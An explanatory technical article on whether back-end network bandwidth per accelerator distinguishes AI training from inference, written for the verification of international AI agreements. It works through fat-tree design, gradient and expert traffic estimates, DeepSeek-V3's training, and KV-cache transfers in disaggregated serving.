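# Back-end network bandwidth per accelerator as a sign of training or inference

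## What the back-end network is and why it was taken as a sign of training

The back-end network of an AI data center carries only data moving between accelerators. An accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic of AI, such as an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) or a Google Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Operators first built separate back-end networks so that many accelerators could train one model together, while clusters that only answered users' requests often had none. People who study AI policy therefore came to treat a back-end network with one fast port per accelerator as a sign that the cluster's owner intended to train models on it.

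The reliability of that sign matters because some proposed international agreements would restrict the training of large models but allow their use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that such an agreement requires a way to tell the two activities apart on monitored hardware. Network bandwidth is one of several candidates, and the classifier in that paper uses another, the physical readings that GPUs already report.

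### The parts of a cluster

Accelerators sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), and servers sit in racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses "cluster" to mean a connected collection of servers and their support equipment. Two kinds of link connect the accelerators. Scale-up links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, are short and very fast, and run inside a server or rack. The scale-out network connects servers or racks through switches and is the main part of the back-end network. An accelerator or server connects to it through a network interface card (NIC).

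Lapukhov's *Routing for AI training (and inference) clusters* gives typical speeds for a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each GPU has 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) through its NIC and 450 GB/s through NVLink. Lapukhov uses this ratio of about nine to one as a rule of thumb for scale-up against scale-out bandwidth. Network engineers usually count in bits, with 8 bits to a byte, so they would give the NIC's speed as 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

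The front-end network links the servers to users, storage and management systems. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during training, this network carries the incoming dataset, logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). The paper calls this traffic "north-south" and the traffic among accelerators "east-west", the usual terms in the trade.

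Around 2011, by Lapukhov's account, large operators ran online services, data analysis and storage over a single network of CPU servers. GPU servers arrived in 2014 and 2015, and at first their data passed through the CPU's memory on its way to the network. Later NICs could read and write GPU memory directly, so operators had to decide whether to connect the GPU's NIC and the CPU's NIC to the same network. Many chose to separate them. Meta (2024) built its back-end network specifically for distributed training, and says it kept that network separate so that it could develop and expand it independently of the rest of the data center. Mattke (2026), in *Building AI Back-End Fabrics*, reports another reason from Tyler Conrad, an engineer at the switch maker Arista, who says that eight accelerators each filling an 800 Gb/s NIC at the same time can bring down an ordinary network that shares its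 switches with them.

"Front-end" and "back-end" describe what each network is used for, and a front-end network can also be fast. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, a reference design for servers with eight B300 GPUs, gives each server two 400 Gb/s ports on the front-end network. That is a nominal 100 Gb/s per accelerator, so servers at a site without a back-end network can still exchange a good deal of data.

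### A fat-tree for 64 accelerators

Most scale-out networks are some form of fat-tree, a network of switches in layers. For example, a fat-tree could connect eight servers, each with eight accelerators and one 400 Gb/s NIC per accelerator, using switches with sixteen 400 Gb/s ports. (One modern 64-port switch could connect all 64 accelerators, but this example uses smaller switches to show the layers.) Each server's eight NICs connect to a separate switch in the lower layer, called a leaf. The leaf's other eight ports connect to the second layer, the spine. The eight leaves have 64 uplinks in total, which fill four spine switches, with two links from each leaf to each spine switch. The whole network uses 12 switches and 128 links.

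The accelerators under one leaf can together send 8 × 400 = 3,200 Gb/s, and the leaf can pass the same amount upward. All 64 accelerators can therefore send at full rate at once, however they are paired, if the switches spread the traffic evenly. Engineers call such a fat-tree non-blocking. Its full-bandwidth domain, the largest group of accelerators that can all exchange data at their full NIC rate at once, is all 64 accelerators.

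A cheaper version keeps only two uplinks per leaf. The 16 uplinks fit into one spine switch, so the network shrinks to 9 switches and 80 links. The capacity below each leaf (3,200 Gb/s) is now four times the capacity above it (800 Gb/s), an oversubscription of 4:1. If every accelerator sends 10 gigabytes to a partner in another server at the same time, the transfer takes 0.2 seconds in the non-blocking network. In the oversubscribed one, eight senders share 800 Gb/s, so each gets 100 Gb/s and the transfer takes 0.8 seconds. Oversubscription may not slow transfers when fewer accelerators send at once. If only two per leaf are sending, each can have its own uplink and still run at 400 Gb/s.

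Both versions use the same NICs, so the installed bandwidth per accelerator is still 400 Gb/s. But the full-bandwidth domain has fallen from 64 accelerators to 8, and those 8 are already connected by faster links inside the server they share.

The wiring can undo part of this. Lapukhov describes a layout called rails, in which the first leaf switch connects to the first accelerator of every server, the second leaf to the second, and so on. Accelerator 1 can then reach accelerator 6 in another server by sending data over NVLink to NIC 6 in its own server, and leaf 6 delivers it without using a spine switch. With rails and software that schedules the transfers well, all 64 accelerators could exchange data at 400 Gb/s even though the uplinks remain oversubscribed 4:1. Both layouts use the same switches, NICs and links, and differ only in how they are cabled.

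The customary ratio for training is 1:1. In Mattke's report, Conrad says this is because all accelerators send data together, and the exchange is complete only when the slowest path has finished. Conrad sells switches, and a 1:1 network needs more of them. After the talk, he corrected himself, saying that some of his customers oversubscribe their back-end networks when they know their workload very well. He gave the example of video, which needs far less scale-out bandwidth than language models.

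### Why training needed the network and serving did not

Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, by running examples through the model and correcting the weights a little at each step. Inference, which operators also call serving, means using the finished model to answer requests.

Each training step corrects the model's weights using a gradient, which measures whether changing each weight would raise or lower the error, and how strongly. To finish sooner, operators run many complete copies of the model, called replicas, at once. Each replica runs on one or more accelerators and processes different examples. At the end of the step, an operation called all-reduce adds up the replicas' gradients, so that they all apply the same update and remain identical. The full gradient has one entry per weight, and in the standard method every replica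 waits for the sum before continuing, so thousands of accelerators have to synchronize at every step.

During inference, replicas of a language model that serve different users have nothing to exchange. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the prompt in a first phase, called prefill, and produces the answer token by token in a second, called decode. Prefill stores intermediate results, called "keys" and "values", for the tokens already read. Decode reads from and adds to this store, the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. All of this happens within one replica, so an operator who wants to serve twice as many users can install a second set of servers and divide the requests between the two sets.

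Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that large-scale training links thousands of chips at high bandwidth, while efficient inference can be done with dozens to low hundreds. Between groups of that size, inference sends only tokens, a few bytes each, while training sends gradients or activations (the intermediate results that one layer of a model passes to the next). Even the inference groups are larger than an eight-chip server, so on their account the presence of a back-end network is weak evidence of training, and the number of accelerators it connects is the main evidence. They also warn that progress in training over slow links may make the distinction ineffective.

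### Google's first two TPUs

The stronger form of the reasoning, that a serving chip needs no links to other accelerators, was once true of real hardware. Google put its first TPU into service in 2015 for inference only and bought ordinary GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a card that plugs into an existing server over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. The card had no chip-to-chip links. Its designers wanted to run whole models inside the chip, and the six models that made up 95% of its workload had between 5 million and 100 million weights. At one byte per weight, the largest took about 100 megabytes of the card's 8 gigabytes of memory.

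In late 2014, with the first TPU in fabrication, the team concluded that a shortage of training capacity was holding back the production of new models. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that the team decided to build "a training chip plus a supercomputer". The second TPU had built-in links to other TPUs, with a total bandwidth of 2.56 terabits per second by his figures. These links joined 256 chips in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect. In The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s New Second-Generation TPU*, Google's Jeff Dean said the first design was smaller in scope because "we were just running inference on a single chip".

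In these two generations, links between accelerators first appeared when the chips were first designed for training. The torus connected the chips directly, without NICs or external switches, so counting NICs would have missed the part of the system that made it fit for training.

Part of the industry still reasons as Google did in 2015. NVIDIA writes in its B300 design that a back-end network is "not necessarily required for inference workloads", because one GPU can hold a model of about 120 billion weights and a server has eight GPUs. NVIDIA adds that a site built without the network cannot be used for training. This must refer to training across several servers, since the eight GPUs inside each server are still linked. The owner can add the network later, but doing so requires downtime.

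The premise that a served model fits into one server no longer always holds at the largest operators. Meta (2025) listed distributed inference and mixture-of-experts models among the new demands on its networks. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so it can be very large while doing little arithmetic per token. Meta (2026) now places the network in the critical path of its clusters for both training and serving, because the parts of a served model sit on different accelerators and the delay between them adds to the user's wait.

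### Who would use the sign, and what they could see

An analyst may have only purchase records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that show how much such records can reveal. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified house only 15% of the total. An order for one 400 Gb/s NIC per accelerator could hint at whether the chips are for training or inference, but the analyst often wouldn't know which building they are in.

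Cloud companies are better placed, since they know what each customer rents. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that customers who want their accelerators on a high-bandwidth network are much more likely than others to intend large-scale training. This comparison between customers is useful for deciding whom to question further, but it predates the changes that Meta reports.

An on-site inspector can open racks and follow cables. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven provide for on-site inspectors, and five provide for restrictions on bandwidth or latency.

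A government checking another's declaration that a site only serves models has the hardest task. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with the resources of a state, who could accept a 20% rise in the cost of training to disguise it. A sign that distinguishes training from inference well among ordinary customers may fail against an opponent who designs the cluster to evade it.

"The bandwidth of the cluster" can mean four different quantities to these people, and the evidence differs for each.

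| Quantity | In the example of 64 accelerators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installed bandwidth per accelerator: scale-out capacity divided by the number of accelerators | 400 Gb/s in both versions | Purchase records; a count of NICs and their rated speeds |
| Size of the full-bandwidth domain | 64 if non-blocking; 8 at 4:1 with one leaf per server | Numbers of switches and links, then the cabling itself |
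| Traffic carried | Between 0 and 400 Gb/s per accelerator | Measurements over time in NICs and switches |
| Traffic allowed by a cap | Whatever limit the parties set | The limiting device, and proof that no path leads around it |

Purchase records nearly settle the first quantity. They narrow the second, since 12 switches and 128 links indicate a different network from 9 switches and 80 links, but the rail layout shows why someone has to inspect the cables. Neither quantity shows how the owner uses the capacity, because a non-blocking network may stand idle or carry inference.

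Some traffic is easier to measure than the rest. Many back-end networks use RoCE v2, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory over Ethernet. Avesani and colleagues point out that standard tools can often capture and analyze its packets. But traffic over NVLink or PCIe is hard to observe without special hardware. Measurements on the scale-out network would miss whatever the accelerators in a server or rack exchange over their scale-up links.

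Unlike the other three, a cap is imposed for verification. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an outside connection with enough bandwidth for tokens but not for gradients. The 400 Gb/s NICs could stay in place under such a limit, so inspectors would learn little about compliance by counting them. They would have to check the connections between groups and use cameras or other continuous monitoring to confirm that nobody adds a cable after they leave.

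## How much network bandwidth training uses

A cap on bandwidth rules out training only if training needs more bandwidth than the cap allows. The amount needed depends on how the operator divides the model and the data among the accelerators, because this determines what data crosses the scale-out network and when.

### What the accelerators exchange in one step

Engineers call the use of many replicas data parallelism. In each step, a replica runs its share of a batch of text through the model from the first layer to the last (the forward pass), then works back through the layers to compute the gradient (the backward pass). The all-reduce sums the replicas' gradients, and a rule called the optimizer uses the sum to change the weights. The replicas exchange only gradients, once per step.

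One replica of a large model does not fit on one accelerator. Training stores the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running totals, which together take about 16 bytes per weight, according to APNIC's *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet registry. DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, so training it would take about 10.7 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 134 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Operators combine several methods to spread this data across accelerators.

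In sharded data parallelism, each accelerator stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state that it works with. It fetches the missing weights from accelerators in other replicas shortly before it needs them, so the scale-out network carries weights as well as gradients.

Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator, or each small group of accelerators, a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage processes a small portion of the batch, called a micro-batch, and sends the activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, the gradients of those activations travel the other way. These transfers are small. DeepSeek-V3 passes about 7,000 numbers per token between layers, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens comes to about 57 megabytes at 2 bytes per number. A 400 Gb/s NIC sends that in just over a millisecond.

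Tensor parallelism splits weight matrices across several accelerators, so each computes part of every multiplication. The accelerators have to combine their partial results inside every layer, for every micro-batch, before any of them can continue. Operators therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one server or rack, where it uses the scale-up links and adds little or no traffic to the scale-out network.

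Expert parallelism places the experts of an MoE model on different accelerators. In every MoE layer, an accelerator sends each of its tokens to the accelerators that hold that token's experts (dispatch) and receives the results (combine). The backward pass repeats both exchanges. Serving an MoE model also produces this all-to-all pattern.

Some of this traffic can travel while the accelerators are computing. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Meta, accelerators often have to wait for an entire tensor-parallel exchange, while pipeline and expert traffic partly overlaps with computation. The largest transfers, gradients and sharded weights, overlap almost completely.

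### Deriving the gradient traffic

A common way to perform an all-reduce is to arrange the accelerators in a ring. Suppose there are four replicas of the model, and four accelerators, one from each replica, hold the same part of it. Each has computed 8 gigabytes of gradients and cuts them into four chunks of 2 gigabytes. In each of the first three rounds, every accelerator sends one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own gradients for that chunk. After three rounds, each accelerator holds one chunk that contains the complete sum. In three more rounds, the accelerators pass the finished chunks around the ring until each has all four. Each accelerator has then sent six chunks, or 12 gigabytes.

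Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, describe the same two phases, each of *n* − 1 rounds for *n* accelerators, in the communication library that NVIDIA supplies for its GPUs. In general, let the model have *P* parameters (another word for weights) with gradients of *b* bytes each. Let *N* be the number of accelerators per replica and *D* the number of replicas. If the model is spread evenly, each accelerator holds *P* × *b* ÷ *N* bytes of gradients. It sends 2(*D* − 1) chunks, each 1/*D* of that size:

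traffic per accelerator per step = 2 × (*D* − 1)/*D* × *P* × *b* ÷ *N*

With many replicas, (*D* − 1)/*D* is close to 1, and the traffic is about 2 × *P* × *b* ÷ *N*.

The full gradient of a 671-billion-parameter model is 1,342 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. If it is split across 72 accelerators, each holds 18.6 gigabytes and sends about twice that, 37 gigabytes, per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, each accelerator sends an average of 3.7 GB/s, or 30 Gb/s, which would keep a 400 Gb/s NIC busy for less than a tenth of the time.

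Seventy-two GPUs per replica is realistic because NVLink joins 72 GPUs in one rack of NVIDIA's GB200 system. Each GPU in the racks that Bonato and colleagues used has 185 gigabytes of memory, so one rack could hold the 10.7 terabytes needed to train this model. Tensor, pipeline and expert traffic could then stay inside the rack, leaving only gradients for the scale-out network. Replicas in other training runs have been of similar size. For example, a run of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B model in *NIXT* (2026), a study of a tool for monitoring GPU communication, used 64 GPUs per replica.

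Ten replicas need nearly the same bandwidth per accelerator as a thousand, so an analyst cannot use this quantity to estimate the size of a training run. The number of rounds does grow with the number of replicas, and the accumulated delay grows with it. Other methods need fewer rounds. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one in which accelerators exchange whole sums in pairs. For 64 accelerators, it takes 6 rounds instead of the ring's 126, but each accelerator sends its gradient volume six times instead of about twice.

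APNIC estimates that sharding raises the traffic by about half. Summing the gradients without redistributing them takes one gradient volume instead of two, but the accelerators may have to collect the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. That would bring the traffic in the example to 45 Gb/s. Summing gradients in 4-byte numbers would double the all-reduce figure to 60 Gb/s.

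Longer training steps lower average bandwidth. The length of a step depends mainly on how many tokens each replica processes before exchanging gradients, so doubling that number roughly halves the bandwidth gradients need. This works only up to a point, because very large batches improve the model less per token. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of accelerators train independently for many steps, reduce the average much further.

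Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, offers a check against a real run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a replica size of 128 GPUs, from 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism. Meta sharded its data parallelism and summed gradients in 4-byte numbers, but kept the collected weights after the forward pass so that it didn't have to collect them again for the backward pass. With weights in 2-byte numbers, the traffic comes to about 19 gigabytes per GPU per step. At the published computing speed, a step of 16 million tokens on 16,384 GPUs would take about 6 seconds. Average traffic is therefore about 25 Gb/s per GPU, over 400 Gb/s links.

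### Why builders install more than ten times the average

An average of 30 Gb/s would be enough only if the transfer could spread evenly over the whole step, but the last gradients are not ready until the backward pass ends, and the replicas then have to wait for them to be summed. The accelerators are idle during any transfer that does not overlap with computation. The table shows the worst case for the 671-billion-parameter example, with 10 seconds of computation and no overlap.

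| Bandwidth per accelerator | Time to send 37 GB | Share of the step spent idle |
|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 0.4 s | 4% |
| 400 Gb/s | 0.7 s | 7% |
| 100 Gb/s | 3.0 s | 23% |
| 30 Gb/s | 9.9 s | 50% |

Real runs do better than this because most gradient traffic overlaps with computation, but the table shows why operators pay for fast networks. Bonato and colleagues cite an estimate that the network accounts for roughly 20% of the cost of training a frontier model. The accelerators account for at most the other 80%, so leaving them idle 23% of the time would waste up to 18% of the total, nearly as much as the network costs.

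Engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies point out in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) that the slowest transfers matter more as a job grows. In a job with tens of thousands of GPUs, a few congested links can hold up all the others. Spare capacity lets the software route around the congestion. Sharded weights and expert traffic also add to the load, and expert traffic can be several times larger than gradient traffic when a layer's experts are in different servers.

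How much bandwidth affects training time varies greatly between models. Bonato and colleagues recorded the communication of real runs and modeled how long each would take at other network speeds. Training Llama 70B on 128 GPUs slowed sharply below 200 Gb/s, with each step taking roughly twice as long at 100 Gb/s as at 200 Gb/s. Going from 800 to 1,600 Gb/s sped up training only slightly but nearly doubled the cost of the network. For Grok-1, xAI's MoE model with 314 billion weights, bandwidth made almost no difference to training time on 4,096 GPUs over the whole range they modeled, from 10 to 1,600 Gb/s.

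These are best-case times. The model leaves out congestion and assumes a fixed chip speed. Faster chips would finish their computation sooner, so less of the transfer time could overlap with it. Even so, the Grok-1 result makes it hard to name a single bandwidth below which training becomes impractical.

### Whether training needs a non-blocking network

Training uses few of the connections that a non-blocking network makes possible. According to an APNIC article, a Meta analysis of traffic in training models the size of GPT-3 (175 billion weights) found that 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data and fewer than 0.25% of pairs carried over 90% of the traffic. The article concludes that a non-blocking network across thousands of GPUs "might be an over-design".

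Meta, a leading developer, acted on this reasoning when it built the Llama 3 cluster, which had 24,000 GPUs in eight blocks of 3,072. The network was non-blocking within each block, but the layer that joined the blocks was oversubscribed 7:1. If all GPUs had sent data to other blocks at once, each would have had about 57 Gb/s instead of 400. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs for one run, so the run had to span at least six blocks.

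The estimated average of 25 Gb/s would fit within 57 Gb/s, and good placement lowers the demand between blocks much further. One block has room for 24 replicas of 128 GPUs, so if a ring visits all the replicas in one block before it moves to the next, only one in 24 of its members sends data out of the block. Meta designed its parallelism and job scheduler to keep traffic within blocks. Its GPUs reached 43% of their peak arithmetic speed in a run on 8,192 GPUs and 41% in a run on 16,384. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop to the smaller share of the batch per replica, not to the network.

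Meta later moved closer to full bandwidth without reaching it. Si and colleagues report that, for its next generation of clusters, with more than 100,000 GPUs, Meta reduced oversubscription between blocks from 7:1 to 2.8:1 to support more complex combinations of parallelism at larger scale. Oversubscription between buildings is also 2.8:1. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, so the software has to keep more data in transit to fill the links.

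OpenAI and Microsoft took the opposite approach. Araujo and colleagues describe a non-blocking network for a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800 Gb/s NIC. The design splits every NIC into eight 100 Gb/s ports and connects each port to a separate network. A switch that would have 64 ports at 800 Gb/s has 512 ports at 100 Gb/s, so two layers of switches can serve 131,072 GPUs. This takes three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical parts as a three-layer network with the same full bandwidth. The two companies use the accompanying transport protocol in production, and the paper includes measurements from a training job on 75,000 GPUs.

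Araujo and colleagues say they want full bandwidth throughout because it makes jobs easier to place. APNIC describes a similar motive among public cloud companies, which do not know what models their customers will train. An owner may therefore build a full-bandwidth domain of 100,000 accelerators because it is convenient and prices have fallen, so the domain does not prove that the owner's training method needs it. An owner without such a domain could still carry out a large training run.

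According to McClure and colleagues, the time to collect sharded weights depends mainly on the accelerator's own links, because every missing slice has to arrive through them. All-to-all exchanges also load the middle of the network. They find that, at recent link speeds, the torus that Google uses is faster for these exchanges below about 50 accelerators, and a non-blocking fat-tree is faster above that. Expert traffic, which uses these exchanges, is therefore the strongest reason to build a non-blocking network, but it runs only among the accelerators that share one set of experts.

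Developers have also trained models on smaller clusters with other network layouts. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) describes a training run on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, which connects groups of switches directly to each other instead of through a spine. Each server had four 200 Gb/s links for four AMD accelerators. Poro's developers found this bandwidth more than sufficient for a model of 34 billion weights, and the layout did not limit them in their tests.

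### DeepSeek-V3 and the restricted H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA modified for sale in China to comply with US export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, write that the H800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, against the H100's 900 GB/s, counting both directions. The H800's bandwidth in one direction is 200 GB/s, of which about 160 GB/s is usable. Its scale-out bandwidth was not reduced. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s NICs, one per GPU, and each NIC delivered about 40 GB/s in practice. Scale-up bandwidth was therefore about four times scale-out bandwidth, compared with nine times for the H100.

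DeepSeek adapted the model and the training method to these links. It avoided tensor parallelism during training, which depends most on NVLink. It used a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which processes one micro-batch while the expert traffic of another is in transit. It also sent tokens to their experts as 1-byte numbers instead of 2-byte ones, which halved the dispatch traffic.

The fourth measure restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per MoE layer, spread over eight servers, and each token uses eight experts. Without the restriction, those eight could be in eight different servers, and the token would have to be sent over the scale-out network eight times. DeepSeek instead sends the token across that network once per selected server, and NVLink distributes it among the GPUs inside. Because of this forwarding, up to 20 of the processing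 units on each GPU had to handle communication instead of computing.

The scale-out network was simpler than a single fat-tree. DeepSeek gave each of the eight NICs in a server its own two-layer network, and no switches connected the eight networks. To send data over a different network, a GPU first passed it to another GPU in the same server. When DeepSeek rewired the cluster so that one network connected all the NICs, each training step took 19.95 seconds instead of 19.93, a difference within measurement error.

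The resulting efficiency was close to Meta's. Zhao and colleagues report that the GPUs reached 39% or 44% of their peak speed, depending on how one counts the arithmetic. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek measured against the peak for 16-bit arithmetic but did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

From the published figures, each GPU sent an estimated average of up to roughly 125 Gb/s through its NIC for expert traffic. At 273 billion tokens per day and 19.9 seconds per step, the cluster processed about 63 million tokens per step, or 31,000 per GPU. In each MoE layer, a token's 7,000 numbers went to up to four servers at 1 byte each and came back at 2 bytes each, for a total of up to 84 kilobytes. Over about 60 layers, that comes to up to 310 gigabytes per GPU per step if the backward pass moved as much data as the forward pass. For the same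 model, the gradient formula gives at most 42 gigabytes per GPU per step if one replica occupied only the 64 GPUs that shared its experts, and less if it occupied more.

A limit on one kind of link did not stop DeepSeek from training a leading model, because the company could shift traffic to another kind that the export rules did not restrict. This is weaker evidence about a cap on the NICs, because the run depended on them. At 30 Gb/s per GPU, the 310 gigabytes would take 83 seconds to send, about four times the length of the actual step. But DeepSeek spread its experts over eight servers because NVLink on its hardware connected GPUs only within a server. An operator with 72 GPUs on NVLink in one rack could keep the expert traffic off the NICs, and the scale-out network would again carry mostly gradients.

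DeepSeek has since dropped one of its compensating measures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor model that no longer limits how many servers a token can go to. The company redesigned its parallelism to keep training efficient without the limit.

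## How separating prefill from decode loads the network

Many operators now run prefill on one set of accelerators and decode on another, so each request's KV cache has to travel between them, usually over the scale-out network. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, found that the complexity of this arrangement still limited its use at scale. *ARK* (2026), a proposal for routing the transfers, calls the arrangement common practice.

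### Why operators separate the phases

Prefill processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel. The accelerator reads each weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits prefill. During decode, the accelerator has to read the weights and the KV cache of the whole conversation again for every new token. It does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits decode. When the accelerator serves many users at once, it can use each weight it reads for all of them, but it still has to read a separate KV cache for each user.

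Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share accelerators. *ELDR* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how a long prefill stalls answers already in progress, and how sharing forces the operator to choose one hardware allocation for two different workloads. With separate pools, the operator can change the ratio of prefill to decode servers and divide the model differently in each. DeepSeek does this in production, using expert-parallel groups of different sizes for prefill and decode, according to Zhao and colleagues. The pools can also use different chips. For example, NVIDIA designed its Rubin CPX for prefill on long prompts, while Groq's processors offer very high memory bandwidth for decode.

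Mitra and colleagues simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations and found that separating prefill from decode helps most for models above about 10 billion weights and for prompts much longer than the answers. Separation does not suit every service, and an operator with a small model can still run both phases on one server and send no KV cache over the network.

### The path of one request

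LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes the handoff in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. A prefill server and a decode server first open a connection for the request. The decode server reserves memory for the KV cache and signals the prefill server to start. The prefill server processes the prompt, and its NICs write the finished cache directly into the decode server's memory. The decode server then generates the answer alone.

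The user's wait depends on when the transfer starts. Yoon and Yu (2026) explain in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* that the Mooncake system sends each layer's part of the cache while prefill is computing the next layers. If the transfer keeps up with the computation, it adds almost nothing to the wait. A common connector for vLLM, another open-source serving program, fetches the cache only after prefill finishes, which adds the full transfer time to the wait for the first token.

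A single transfer can be large. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, gives a cache size of about 40 GiB (43 gigabytes) for a prompt of 128,000 tokens on a typical model with 70 billion weights. Four accelerators with 400 Gb/s NICs could send it in about 0.2 seconds if each held a quarter of the cache. A single 25 Gb/s link would need almost 14 seconds.

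### The bandwidth formulas

The cache comes from attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to the tokens before it. Attention runs several parallel operations called heads. In many models, groups of heads share one set of keys and values, and each such set counts as one key-value head. Mitra and colleagues give two formulas for the bandwidth needed to keep the transfer from delaying either phase. Egress is what a prefill accelerator sends, and ingress is what a decode accelerator receives:

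egress per accelerator = (*L* × *B*₁ × *ISL* × *d* × *H* × *e*) ÷ (*FTL* × *G*₁)

ingress per accelerator = (*L* × *B*₂ × *ISL* × *d* × *H* × *e*) ÷ (*TTL* × *OSL* × *G*₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | Number of layers |
| *B*₁, *B*₂ | Requests processed together by one prefill replica (*B*₁) or one decode replica (*B*₂) |
| *ISL* | Length of the prompt in tokens (input sequence length) |
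| *d* | Numbers in the key, or in the value, of one head |
| *H* | Key-value heads per layer |
| *e* | Bytes per stored number |
| *FTL* | Time to complete prefill, in seconds (first-token latency) |
| *TTL* | Time to produce each token of the answer, in seconds (token-to-token latency) |
| *OSL* | Length of the answer in tokens (output sequence length) |
| *G*₁, *G*₂ | Accelerators in the prefill or decode replica that hold different parts of the cache |

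Neither formula includes a factor of 2 for storing both a key and a value. Llama-3.1 405B has 126 layers and eight key-value heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At 2 bytes per number, the formula gives 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 258,048 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues list 516,096 bytes for the same model, exactly twice as much. Mitra and colleagues define *e* as the "number of KV cache bytes per token", which doesn't make clear whether *e* was meant to count both the key and the value. For models of this kind, *e* has to be 4 rather than 2 when each number takes 2 bytes.

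DeepSeek-V3 needs no such correction. Its attention design, multi-head latent attention (MLA), compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per layer and stores only that vector. Zhao and colleagues report 70,272 bytes per token, which corresponds to 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, at 2 bytes each.

In the egress formula, *B*₁ × *ISL* ÷ *FTL* is the number of prompt tokens a replica processes per second. The bandwidth is that rate times the cache size per token, divided by the number of accelerators.

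Longer prompts reduce the demand for network bandwidth on the prefill side. The cache grows in proportion to the prompt, but prefill time grows faster because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. In LMSYS's tests on servers with eight H100 GPUs working on large batches, each server processed 57,674 tokens per second with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and 50,302 with prompts of about 4,000.

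In measurements of single requests, the decline in data rate appears only with long prompts. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, divides the size of one request's cache by its prefill time for several models on eight H200 GPUs. For MiniMax-M2.5, which has 229 billion weights, the result rises from 5 Gb/s at 1,000 tokens to 60 Gb/s at 32,000, then falls to 48 Gb/s at 128,000. The rate rises at first because short prompts that arrive one at a time do not give the GPUs enough parallel work. Even the 60 Gb/s peak is only 7.5 Gb/s per GPU.

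On the decode side, the length of the answer matters more than the length of the prompt. A decode replica receives the cache once and then generates the whole answer, so doubling the answer's length halves how often the replica needs a new cache. Mitra and colleagues assume that the time per token grows in proportion to the prompt, as the cache does, so the prompt's length roughly cancels out of the bandwidth required.

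### An example from DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek's inference service averaged 73,700 input tokens per second for each server with eight H800 GPUs, including cache hits, according to DeepSeek figures cited in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. A cache hit is a token whose keys and values the service has kept from an earlier request, so prefill doesn't have to compute them again. LMSYS gives 32,206 tokens per second for the same service without cache hits, so hits made up about 56% of the input.

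This calculation includes tokens from cache hits because, according to Yoon and Yu, DeepSeek picks a decode server by load at every turn of a conversation and sends it the full cache. For DeepSeek-V3, 73,700 tokens per second at 70,272 bytes each come to 5.2 GB/s per server. That is 0.65 GB/s, or 5.2 Gb/s, for each of the server's eight GPUs, which is little more than 1% of a 400 Gb/s NIC's capacity. The table repeats the calculation for two models with larger caches.

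| Model | KV cache per token | Average per GPU at DeepSeek's input rate | Average per GPU with the rate adjusted for the model's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 5.2 Gb/s | 5.2 Gb/s |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 24 Gb/s | 15 Gb/s |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 38 Gb/s | 4 Gb/s |

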